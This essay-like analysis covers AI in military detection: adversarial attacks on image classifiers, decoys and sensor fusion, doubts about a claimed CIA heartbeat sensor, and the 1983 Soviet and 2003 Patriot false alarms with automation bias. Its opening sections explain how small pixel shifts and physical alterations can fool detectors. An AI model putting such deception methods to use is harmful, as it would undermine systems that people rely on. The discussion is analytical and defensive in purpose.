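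Suppose an opponent shifts every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction. The shift is a twenty-fifth of the noise, so a person still sees nothing, but the averages change sign and the model is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. A smaller shift can reverse the answers of a model that adds up more pixels to use fainter evidence.

The usual safeguard is for a person to check the image. This works well when people know the model is no better than they are at recognising launchers, so they can dismiss a detection in a plainly empty car park. But if the model has often been right about launchers that nobody could see, an analyst who sees nothing has little reason to overrule it.

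Engineers can train a model on adversarial examples so that it stops relying on fragile patterns. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave 30 of 100 features in a small artificial network a strong signal and the other 70 a weak one. A network trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where an ordinary network kept all 100. This supports the idea of a trade-off between detecting more and being harder to fool, but the result is unsurprising because the permitted attacks were roughly five to eight times as strong as a single weak signal.

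The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is also not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial cases in which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. Engineers have to measure how much accuracy a real detector loses when they make it robust.

### From image files to real objects

An opponent can rarely edit a rival's satellite pictures, so he has to alter what they show, such as a truck or the ground around it. The deception has to work from different angles and in different light. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence about which deceptions might survive these changes. It distinguishes attacks that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots peculiar to one trained model. The test is whether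 an attack also affects other copies of the model, trained the same way from different random starting points.

The researchers then randomly flipped, cropped and rotated the altered pictures and changed their colours. Ordinary attacks still produced the intended wrong answer 95.1 per cent of the time, but attacks designed not to affect the other copies did so only 3.9 per cent of the time, and the model usually returned to the correct answer.

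A deception that relies on one model's blind spots would therefore probably fail outdoors, while one that uses real patterns might work. This is an inference, because Crawford and colleagues tested digital photographs of everyday objects and house numbers. Satellite and drone pictures also vary with height, haze and motion.

Training a model against attacks makes it harder to deceive, but not impossible. On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change pixels by up to about an eighth of the full brightness range to reliably manipulate the real patterns used by such a model. People may well notice changes that large, which would help the defender considerably. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on pictures stripped of fragile patterns also made models fairly robust, but when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the model classified only 2.0 per cent of pictures correctly under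 attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for one trained directly against attacks.

Physical deception in recent wars has mostly been cruder. American agencies could not tell how many of the Iranian launchers destroyed in 2026 were dummies, and Russia has altered the sound of its drones. Building dummy launchers and changing how a drone sounds require no knowledge of neural networks.

### Deception and distribution shift

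Many wartime failures come from distribution shift, such as smoke covering a road or a power cut darkening a town, and involve no deception. In Laos, a vibration sensor might have responded both to frogs, which were a natural source of error, and to animals herded to deceive it.

Engineers can often deal with smoke by collecting pictures of smoky roads and retraining the model, but an opponent trying to deceive the model will respond to retraining by changing his methods. He may even corrupt the new training data. For example, if an air force mistakenly labels the dummies it has bombed as launchers and trains its next model on those images, that model will be more likely to mistake dummies for launchers.

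Peacetime tests mostly measure how a detector performs on average, whereas an opponent looks for the conditions in which it performs worst. The two definitions that Ilyas and colleagues give differ in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to park and cover a launcher, and the detector fails on ten of them. Testers who try 100 at random have about a one in three chance of finding no failures. If the owner finds one of the ten and uses it for every launcher, the detection probability falls from 99 per cent to zero.

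Testers also know where their own trucks are, so they can correct mistakes that would go unnoticed in a war. According to the foreword to Nalty's history, equipment that excels in trials can still disappoint in war, though equipment that disappoints in one war can prove its worth in a later one. A better test would give a separate team the time, money and freedom to try to fool the detector, though even that team could only guess which tricks a foreign army is saving for a war.

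### Will AI help hiders or finders?

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help hiders more than finders. He thinks AI could add to the fog of war, contrary to what strategists often expect, because techniques for interpreting evidence can also help produce convincing false evidence. An attacker that could not trust its picture of the enemy's forces would have good reason not to strike first, so deception could strengthen deterrence.

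Hiders have some built-in advantages. The owner of a missile force knows which launchers are real, and can disguise real launchers as dummies or dummies as real launchers. It can also mislead a rival about how good its own sensors are, which costs less than building dummies. The resulting uncertainty discourages an attack, but it can also lead a nervous government to misread an exercise.

*From Deception to Attrition*, a War on the Rocks essay by the former Moldovan defence official Dumitru Minzarari, is more optimistic about finders. He expects AI connected directly to radars, cameras and satellites to overcome the shortage of data, and argues that the outcome of a battle depends on which side is more exposed to the other's fire. In his example, a force of 30 can defeat one of 100 if it destroys more than about 3.3 enemy units for each one it loses. The essay does not discuss decoys, and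 the example partly supports Geist, since the smaller force can win by being harder to find.

The stronger argument that finders have the advantage is that a decoy has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Suppose an attacker faces 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and has four kinds of sensor that err independently. Each sensor recognises a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a decoy for a launcher 50 per cent of the time.

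| Rule for choosing targets | Launchers targeted | Decoys targeted |
|---|---|---|
| All four sensors must agree | 66 | 56 |
| At least three must agree | 95 | 281 |

With 500 warheads, the attacker could use the second rule and aim at all 376 objects. If each warhead works 95 per cent of the time, about ten launchers would survive. If the attacker could not tell launchers from decoys, about 52 would survive. Combining sensors therefore helps the attacker a great deal, but ten launchers could still retaliate.

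Combining sensors helps when a decoy fools one sensor but not another. It helps most when a decoy would have to reproduce a launcher's heat, radar echo, movement and radio traffic, which might make it almost as expensive as a launcher. Watching for weeks also helps, because observers eventually notice that a decoy never refuels. Geist's view is more convincing when the search is short, when all the sensors share a weakness, or when a few surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack. At least one of these conditions usually holds for a large nuclear force in a crisis, but they may not hold for a country with ten launchers under constant surveillance.

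### A simulated race

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulate a related race between governments that try to build nuclear weapons in secret and those that try to catch them. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a prediction. It gives the hiders' technology a score P, which starts at 20, and the finders' technology a score D, which starts at 50. P grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial progress in AI and manufacturing. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after crises. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

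0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

The finders detect about 98 per cent of programmes if they lead by 10 points, and about 12 per cent if they trail by 10.

The model assumes that governments around the world start one secret programme every 20 years on average. In some runs, this rate rises up to fourfold when hiding becomes easy. Others add a crash programme, with larger and earlier improvements in detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

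| Doubling time of hiders' technology | Usual detection | Crash programme | Usual detection, rising attempts | Crash programme, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| About 2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance.

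When the rate of attempts is fixed, the results depend almost entirely on how long the hiders are ahead. Each year of their lead adds about 0.045 undetected attempts, and the other years add almost none. In the fastest case, the hiders take the lead after about 13 months. The crash programme delays this by only about four months, so it achieves little. In the slowest case, the programme keeps the finders ahead for the whole decade.

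The assumptions favour hiders in the long run, because the hiders' score can reach 120 while the finders' never exceeds 82, even with the crash programme. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their own equation implies a reduction of about 6 per cent.

Their advice to improve detection early is sound if concealment technology advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, they expect that controlling the technology and trying to reduce governments' desire for nuclear weapons will work better than adding sensors.

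The simulation is less useful for predicting whether mobile launchers can stay hidden. The states that hunt for launchers can also buy commercial satellites and AI, so their technology may improve as smoothly as the hiders'. However, hiding launchers is easier in one respect than hiding a secret weapons programme, which discovery can ruin. A missile force can lose most of its launchers and still retaliate with the rest.

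## The claimed detection of a heartbeat in Iran

In April 2026 the New York Post reported that the CIA had used a quantum sensor and AI to find an American airman in Iran by the magnetic field of his heartbeat. Physicists think the claim is almost certainly false, and a short calculation supports them. But Iran cannot inspect the device, called Ghost Murmur, so it has to judge the claim from hints, leaks and textbook physics.

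### What officials said

A shoulder-fired missile brought down an American F-15E fighter south of Isfahan on 2 April. The two crew members landed five miles apart, and helicopters soon picked up the pilot. The other officer, call sign Bravo, climbed a 7,000-foot ridgeline with a broken back and hid for nearly two days. According to CBS News' *Badly wounded U.S. Air Force officer climbed 7,000 foot Iranian ridgeline*, he sent messages as the first night fell, so commanders knew he was alive and moving.

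At a White House briefing on 6 April, President Trump credited Bravo's "very sophisticated beeper-type apparatus" with saving his life, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency had used human assets and "exquisite technologies", had run a campaign to mislead the Iranians, and had confirmed on Saturday morning that Bravo was alive in a mountain crevice. *Ghost Murmur* (2026), a Military.com article, adds Trump's remark that American personnel could see "something moving" from as far as 40 miles away at night, and notes that neither man identified the technology.

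The Media Line's *Rescue Mission in Iran Included CIA Misdirection, Fox Reports* says that American officials at first feared the beacon's signal was an Iranian trap. They therefore needed independent confirmation, which Reuters reported that Israeli intelligence helped provide. CBS News also credits the CIA with "top-secret technology" that pinpointed Bravo, but does not describe the technology.

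### What the unnamed sources added

The claim that a heartbeat was detected comes from two unnamed sources in the New York Post's story of 7 April, which the newsletter tuzarapost (2026) reposted as *The Secret, Never-Before-Used CIA Tool that Helped Find Airman Downed in Iran*. They said the tool, Ghost Murmur, combined synthetic diamond sensors with AI that isolated the heartbeat from background noise. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division supposedly developed it and tested it on Black Hawk helicopters. The company declined to comment.

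The sources gave no range for the tool. One said that it worked best in remote places and needed a lot of processing time, and called the site "about as clean an environment as you could ask for", with almost no other people nearby. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, later told CBS News that about 1,500 Iranian troops were within ten miles of Bravo.

The source also said that the beacon's signal mattered less than Bravo having to leave his crevice to send it, which fits the claim badly. Rock barely weakens a slowly changing magnetic field, so a magnetometer should have worked about as well while he was inside, whereas a camera would have needed him to come out. According to the source, his body heat against the cool desert gave operators a second confirmation. CBS News' *Newly declassified videos show the moments downed Air Force officers were rescued* (2026) describes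 surveillance camera footage of Bravo during the pickup.

On 8 April Trump told the Post that the tool had been "very important". He also said that nobody knew what it was, so his remark is better evidence for some secret device than for a heartbeat detector. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *CIA Uses AI System 'Ghost Murmur' to Rescue Downed Pilot in Iran* (2026), contained AI-generated text that mentioned doubts about the system but still treated its role as fact, partly because the rescue had succeeded. The rescue's success shows that somebody found Bravo, but not whether they used a heartbeat detector or a camera.

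### How quickly a heartbeat fades

The electrical currents that make the heart beat also create a magnetic field. This field peaks at roughly 100 picotesla (trillionths of a tesla) around the surface of the chest, about 10 centimetres from the source. The Earth's field is about half a million times stronger. Diamond sensors can detect the heart's field through defects in which a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Lasers and microwaves make these defects give off light that changes slightly with the surrounding field.

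Like a submarine's magnetic field, the heart's weakens with the cube of distance:

B(r) = B₀ × (r₀/r)³

Here B₀ is the field at a starting distance r₀, and B(r) is the field at distance r. One kilometre is 10,000 times as far as 10 centimetres, so the field there is a trillionth as strong. Forty miles, or 64 kilometres, is about 644,000 times as far as 10 centimetres, so the field there is about 4 parts in 10¹⁸ of its strength at 10 centimetres.

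Repetition can help, because a heart beats more than once a second. If the noise in each beat is random, adding up N beats raises the signal relative to the noise by √N. To make a signal B stand out from noise of size σ, a sensor needs about

N = (σ/B)²

beats. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so the listening time grows with the sixth power, and doubling the range takes 64 times as long. The table assumes a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and a noise level of 0.1 picotesla per beat. That is the sensitivity Coy assumed for detecting submarines.

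| Distance | Field compared with 10 cm | Listening time for one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 thousandth | One heartbeat |
| 10 m | 1 millionth | 10 days |
| 100 m | 1 billionth | 27,000 years |
| 1 km | 1 trillionth | 27 billion years |
| 40 miles | 4 parts in 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²¹ years |

The times in the table ignore noise from outside the sensor. With about 10 picotesla of random noise, the amount that remained in the aircraft measurements Coy cited, each time would be 10,000 times longer.

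### Why AI cannot recover the signal

Training a model to recognise the shape of a heartbeat would not improve on the calculation above, which already assumes that the software knows this shape exactly. With the noise assumed in the table, even the best possible test for whether a man was one kilometre away, using data from one heartbeat, would be right about 50.00000002 per cent of the time, because the recordings with and without him are almost identical.

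AI is more useful against noise that follows a pattern. Hospitals often use two sensors and subtract one reading from the other, which removes interference that reaches both. If one sensor is 10 centimetres from the heart and the other 20, the heart's field is only an eighth as strong at the second sensor, so the subtraction keeps most of the signal. One kilometre from the heart, the field differs by only 0.3 per cent between two sensors a metre apart, so subtraction would remove nearly all of the heartbeat along with the noise.

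The physicist Chad Orzel points out another problem in Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, which is that sheep, dogs and jackrabbits have heartbeats too. By the cube law, if their hearts were equally strong, an animal 100 metres from the sensor would produce a thousand times the field there of a man one kilometre away. Bradley Roth, who has reviewed the history of the research, told the magazine that researchers still measure the heart's field from a few centimetres away, usually in shielded laboratories, and can barely do it even then.

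The published experiments are consistent with Roth's assessment. The Quantum Insider's *Did a Quantum Sensor Help Rescuers Find a Downed American Pilot?* describes a 2026 preprint in which diamond sensors detected a human heartbeat without touching the body, but only after researchers combined many beats and filtered out noise. Another team measured a living rat's heart with the sensor very close to the animal.

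### The best defence of the claim

Defenders of the claim should not rely on the 40-mile figure. *Donald Trump reveals secret CIA 'Ghost Murmur' tool was 'very important'* (McDonald, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether Trump meant Ghost Murmur when he mentioned that distance. The phrase "something moving" also sounds more like a description of a camera image than of a pulse.

Thad Walker, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, guessed that if the description was accurate, a drone had carried a group of diamond sensors close to the airman, which would be closer to possible. He said that detecting a heartbeat from even 100 metres would be astounding, though not impossible in a magnetically quiet place with plenty of time. The best sensors he knew of would need to average their readings for days.

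Even this seems optimistic. To cut the table's 27,000 years to ten days, the drone would need about a million sensors with independent noise, or far better sensors than the table assumes. Ratcliffe said that the CIA had confirmed Bravo's position much sooner than that, about a day and a half after the jet went down.

The operators would also need to know where to look. One of the Post's sources spoke of "a thousand square miles of desert". A drone that detects heartbeats within 100 metres would have to hover in about 82,000 places to cover that area, and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 80 false detections. At best, such a device could have checked a location that the beacon or a spy had already supplied. A secret programme may well be ahead of published research, but it would have to be ahead by many orders of magnitude to find a man this way, and a thermal camera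 can often do the same job.

### Why outsiders cannot tell

A secret sensor makes military strategy less predictable, because rivals who cannot test it can only guess what its owner can do. If Ghost Murmur worked, outsiders would expect vague official statements, anonymous leaks and no comment from the manufacturer. They would expect much the same if a source had misunderstood a briefing, or if someone had made up the heartbeat detection to protect the real method.

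The leak about heartbeats is very weak evidence that the device exists. If such a leak is about equally likely whether or not the device exists, then by Bayes' rule the odds stay about where they were before the leak, and they were already very low because of the physics.

Orzel suspects that somebody was "yanking a reporter's chain", or spreading disinformation to make others believe in a secret technology. The CIA did deceive Iran that week, spreading false stories that American forces had already found Bravo and were taking him out by sea, according to Fox News as summarised by The Media Line. That makes a cover story plausible, but no public evidence shows that Ghost Murmur was one, and the sources may have been mistaken.

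AI also makes true claims harder to prove. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that AI's opacity and states' incentives for secrecy make it especially difficult to signal capabilities by revealing or brandishing them. Even if the CIA had shown reporters a recording of Bravo's heartbeat, Iran could not have learned from that one success how often the system failed.

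### When states reveal a secret sensor

Brendan Green and Austin Long, who also studied the hunt for Soviet mobile missiles, have examined why a state might disclose such a capability. Their essay *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they describe the trade-off. Revealing a capability that depends on secrecy allows rivals to adapt to it, but concealing it leaves them "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

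Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition, when they can gain political influence and no battle is imminent. They expect a state to disclose a capability more readily when the rival may be unable to counter it, and when it could be duplicated, presumably because losing it would then matter less.

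Ghost Murmur, if real, does badly on both conditions. The Post's sources described it as a new tool on its first mission and gave no sign that the CIA had a substitute. A decoy would also be very cheap. A one-square-centimetre loop of wire carrying pulses of about 10 milliamps produces roughly the same magnetic field as a heart, and Iran could scatter thousands of these loops across a mountain. Revealing the sensor might have discouraged Iranian troops from hunting the next airman, but they would also have learned how to hide him if they captured him.

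A careful government with a working heartbeat detector would therefore probably have kept quiet about it. This makes a deliberate disclosure of a real device less likely, but it doesn't make an unauthorised leak less likely. At the same briefing, Trump complained that someone had leaked the news that a second airman was missing.

States also have options between silence and full disclosure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, suggests revealing what a force can do while hiding how it does it. Ratcliffe had already done this when he said that the CIA could find a man in a mountain crevice. The heartbeat claim added little to that message, and it either revealed the method to Iran or misled Iran about it, depending on whether it was true.

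A bluff can be useful for that reason. Mahnken argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal just enough to provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand. His case studies include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, which were real. A government could achieve the same effect just by telling a reporter about a sensor that doesn't exist, but if caught, it will find it harder to convince anyone that its next real sensor exists.

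### How an opponent should respond

Nobody disputes that American forces found an injured man on a mountain within two days while Iranian troops were searching for him. That gives Iran good reason to improve its defences against thermal cameras, look for informants and practise locating rescue beacons, whether or not Ghost Murmur exists.

A laboratory could test the physics without access to the device by using a good magnetometer to measure a volunteer's heartbeat in a shielded room at 10, 20 and 40 centimetres. If the heart's magnetic field falls about eightfold with each doubling of distance, the same law limits any American sensor that relies on that field. The experiment cannot rule out a different secret method, but it could make the claimed magnetic detection very hard to believe.

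If the chance that a claim is true is p, and being unprepared would cost L, a precaution that fully prevents the loss is worth buying only if it costs less than p × L. With a one-in-a-million chance and a billion-dollar loss, the limit is 1,000 dollars, which would pay for a box of wire loops and batteries but not for magnetically shielded bunkers.

Overreacting to the claim could do much more harm than wasting money. If the CIA invented the heartbeat story to protect an informant, Iranian officers working on magnetic shielding are helping to keep him safe. The danger is greater for a country with nuclear weapons. A sensor that could detect a heartbeat from 40 miles away could also find the crew of a mobile missile launcher inside a tunnel. A government that believed such a sensor existed might conclude that it could no longer hide its launchers, and put them on higher alert or plan to fire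 their missiles on warning of an attack.

Dismissing quantum magnetometers entirely would also be a mistake. *Quantum's Quietest Branch* (Chávez and Yao, 2026) calls the heartbeat story "almost certainly not what happened", but argues that the sensors are ready for other military uses, including navigation without GPS and mapping underground areas. Chávez and Yao may be too optimistic about the timing, but these tasks involve much stronger or closer magnetic sources than a distant heart. A country that ignores magnetometers because of the Ghost Murmur story could leave its tunnels exposed to them, even though the sensors could not detect the people inside.

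## Acting on warnings that nobody can see: 1983 and 2003

An officer who receives a missile warning has minutes to judge it, whereas Iran has had months to think about the heartbeat story, and the officer usually cannot see or hear anything that would confirm the warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a satellite system that reported American missiles. In 2003 American crews believed Patriot air-defence systems that had mistaken allied aircraft for enemy missiles, and three airmen died. Both systems followed rules written by engineers rather than using machine learning, so investigators could at least look for the rule that had failed. People who receive warnings from learned models face the same difficulty in deciding whether to believe them, and it is probably worse.

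### The Soviet alarm

The Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), looked for the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American silos. Sunlight reflected from clouds is also bright in infrared, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how the designers tried to exclude it. Each satellite climbed to about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where it saw the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile appeared against black space. The detectors probably also accepted only a narrow band of infrared that missile exhaust emits strongly and the atmosphere absorbs, so most reflected sunlight would fade on its long path through the air. The air also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, but the designers accepted that delay to get fewer false alarms.

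Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. Forden and colleagues suspect that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight straight at the satellite. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox they could direct it at the satellite, and there was little air above them to absorb it. The computer reported one launch, then four more. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

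PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. The Soviet military had formally accepted Oko only in December 1982, so this was its first September in service. Engineers would call this problem distribution shift if it occurred in a learned model.

### What Petrov could check

Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data, and had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). A red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensor, which did not confirm the launches, but Petrov was still unsure and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

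Russia Matters also lists among Petrov's reasons that the ground radars had detected nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would have shown nothing during his ten minutes even if the attack had been real. A missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning.

His other reasons came from outside the system. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he did not expect a surprise attack. He also knew better than most that the system was new and unreliable, because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving its algorithms.

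Bayes' rule shows how much such reasons can matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the system produced a false alarm like this one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would mean only about a 1 per cent chance that an attack was under way. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but nobody in the bunker had better ones. An attacker who knew what Soviet officers expected could also have exploited this reasoning by beginning with five missiles.

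### How close it came

Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, which received alarms fairly regularly. If the General Staff had taken this one seriously, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which allows a launch order to pass through the communication system. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order.

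Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, though he acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist. His argument about the procedure is persuasive, but it is harder to know whether frightened leaders would have followed it.

Distrust of the equipment also helped. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Officers used to a nearly perfect system might have been less suspicious.

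### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot combines a ground radar, a computer and interceptor missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both men on board. The crew had seen the aircraft displayed as a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

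The computer classified tracks partly by how they moved. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. It also checked IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a radio signal with a code. The Tornado did not answer, and the British inquiry thought its IFF had probably lost power without warning the crew.

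All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had little information beyond what their own radar and computer gave them. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But a crew who believed the symbol had good reason to think that waiting would kill them.

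The American and British inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence. The British inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but not to identify false alarms. The British explanation is more useful, because armed forces should expect IFF to fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

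### Two batteries and one Navy jet

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The inquiry's published summary took more than 20 months to appear and did not explain the misidentification. Batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake about the same aircraft, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it may seem.

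Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. It also mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the false-alarm rate was only about one per 20,000 sorties. But because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

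The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was used in, and recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to earlier flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. That explanation is compatible with the inquiries' findings, since somebody had to choose the broad criteria long before the crew saw the symbol.

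### What carries over to learned models

After the 1983 alarm, engineers rewrote the Soviet program to filter out reflections. The British inquiry could similarly say that Patriot's criteria should have been narrower. Engineers would have to retrain a learned detector, then test whether the mistake was gone and whether new ones had appeared.

Petrov's crew could compare the computer's report with an image they could interpret. If a model relies on a pattern nobody can perceive, an image that shows nothing is no longer a reason to doubt the model. An officer could still ask whether an attack was plausible and whether the system had made mistakes before. Rare targets and short deadlines cause the same problems whether people wrote the system's rules or a model learned them.

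### Confirmation from a different kind of sensor

Nuclear warning systems usually check an alert independently by comparing data from satellites, which detect heat, with data from ground radars, which detect echoes from the missile or its warheads. Sunlit clouds can cause false alarms in the satellites but not in the radars.

On 9 November 1979 American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at a command centre in Colorado. Forden and colleagues report that American leaders looked at the raw data from their warning satellites, which showed no launches. This check worked because it bypassed the computer producing the false attack, while another display connected to that computer would have shown the same missiles.

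A second sensor can provide reassurance only about the places it covers. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Its discarded third stage followed at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but an attacker could have used that path to blind the radars with a nuclear explosion. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar operators probably never received the notice. Russian satellites could show that no missiles had left the American silos, but they could not rule out other Tridents in the Atlantic or Pacific.

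After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union added a second view to confirm warnings. From 1984, a satellite in a different orbit apparently watched the American missile fields from another angle, so that a cloud could not reflect the sun at both satellites at once. This addressed the known fault, but both satellites still relied on infrared. Reflected sunlight has also affected satellite images outside the Oko system. Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes a later image of a rocket launch in which a similar alignment made distant clouds unusually bright.

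Confirmation also takes time. Satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning and radars 15, so leaders who waited for both had only 15 minutes left to decide. This fits Podvig's view that the satellites could confirm an attack but did not give Soviet leaders more time.

### When two sensors share a mistake

The search for mobile launchers shows how much independence matters. One sensor gave 95 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose the attacker checks each of these with a second sensor that has the same error rates. It confirms

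95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 true reports

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false report

Almost 99 per cent of the remaining reports are real, compared with 9 per cent before. But this holds only if the sensors err independently. If a share s of the first sensor's false alarms also fools the second, the number that survive is

1,000 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.001]

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | True reports left | False reports left | Chance that a report is true |
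|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 90 | 11 | 89% |
| 10% | 90 | 101 | 47% |
| 50% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

If the two sensors made exactly the same correct and false detections, the second would add nothing. An officer would see both systems flag the same 1,095 targets, of which 1,000 were false.

Feeding both sensors into one model can introduce shared errors even if the sensors are independent. The model may have learned to give the infrared data little weight, so a report labeled as coming from two sensors may mostly reflect the radar. A flaw in the model can also produce a false report from two harmless signals. Combining the data may still improve accuracy on average, but the officer can no longer treat the two sensors as independent evidence.

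Separate models can share mistakes through their training data. Developers often save labour by using one sensor's reports to label another's recordings. If the first sensor's reports identify fuel trucks as launchers, a model trained on the second sensor's recordings learns to make the same mistake. Two nuclear-warning models might learn from the same simulated attack and inherit the same wrong assumption about how missiles behave.

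Engineers can test whether two systems' false alarms share a cause by running both over a million tiles known to contain no launchers. If each produces 1,000 false alarms, chance alone would make them agree on about one tile. Agreement on 50 would suggest a common cause. The result applies only to the conditions tested.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or follow a machine's report even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments that found both errors. People with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than those without one. Some trusted the aid even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

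Army researchers saw something similar in Patriot units. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* says that the general who requested their review worried about a lack of vigilance and an "unwarranted trust in automation". According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the work, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This seems to describe the problem fairly, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had been fully trained. They had learned to trust the system, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

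People can also trust machines too little. Other experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make a mistake. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system.

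People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a bias that levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were ordinary adults at no risk from a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show how a missile crew would behave.

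CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system to examine how an organisation's policies affect automation bias. It also finds, from aviation, that display design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The Navy has not eliminated friendly fire. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024.

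### Whether explanations help

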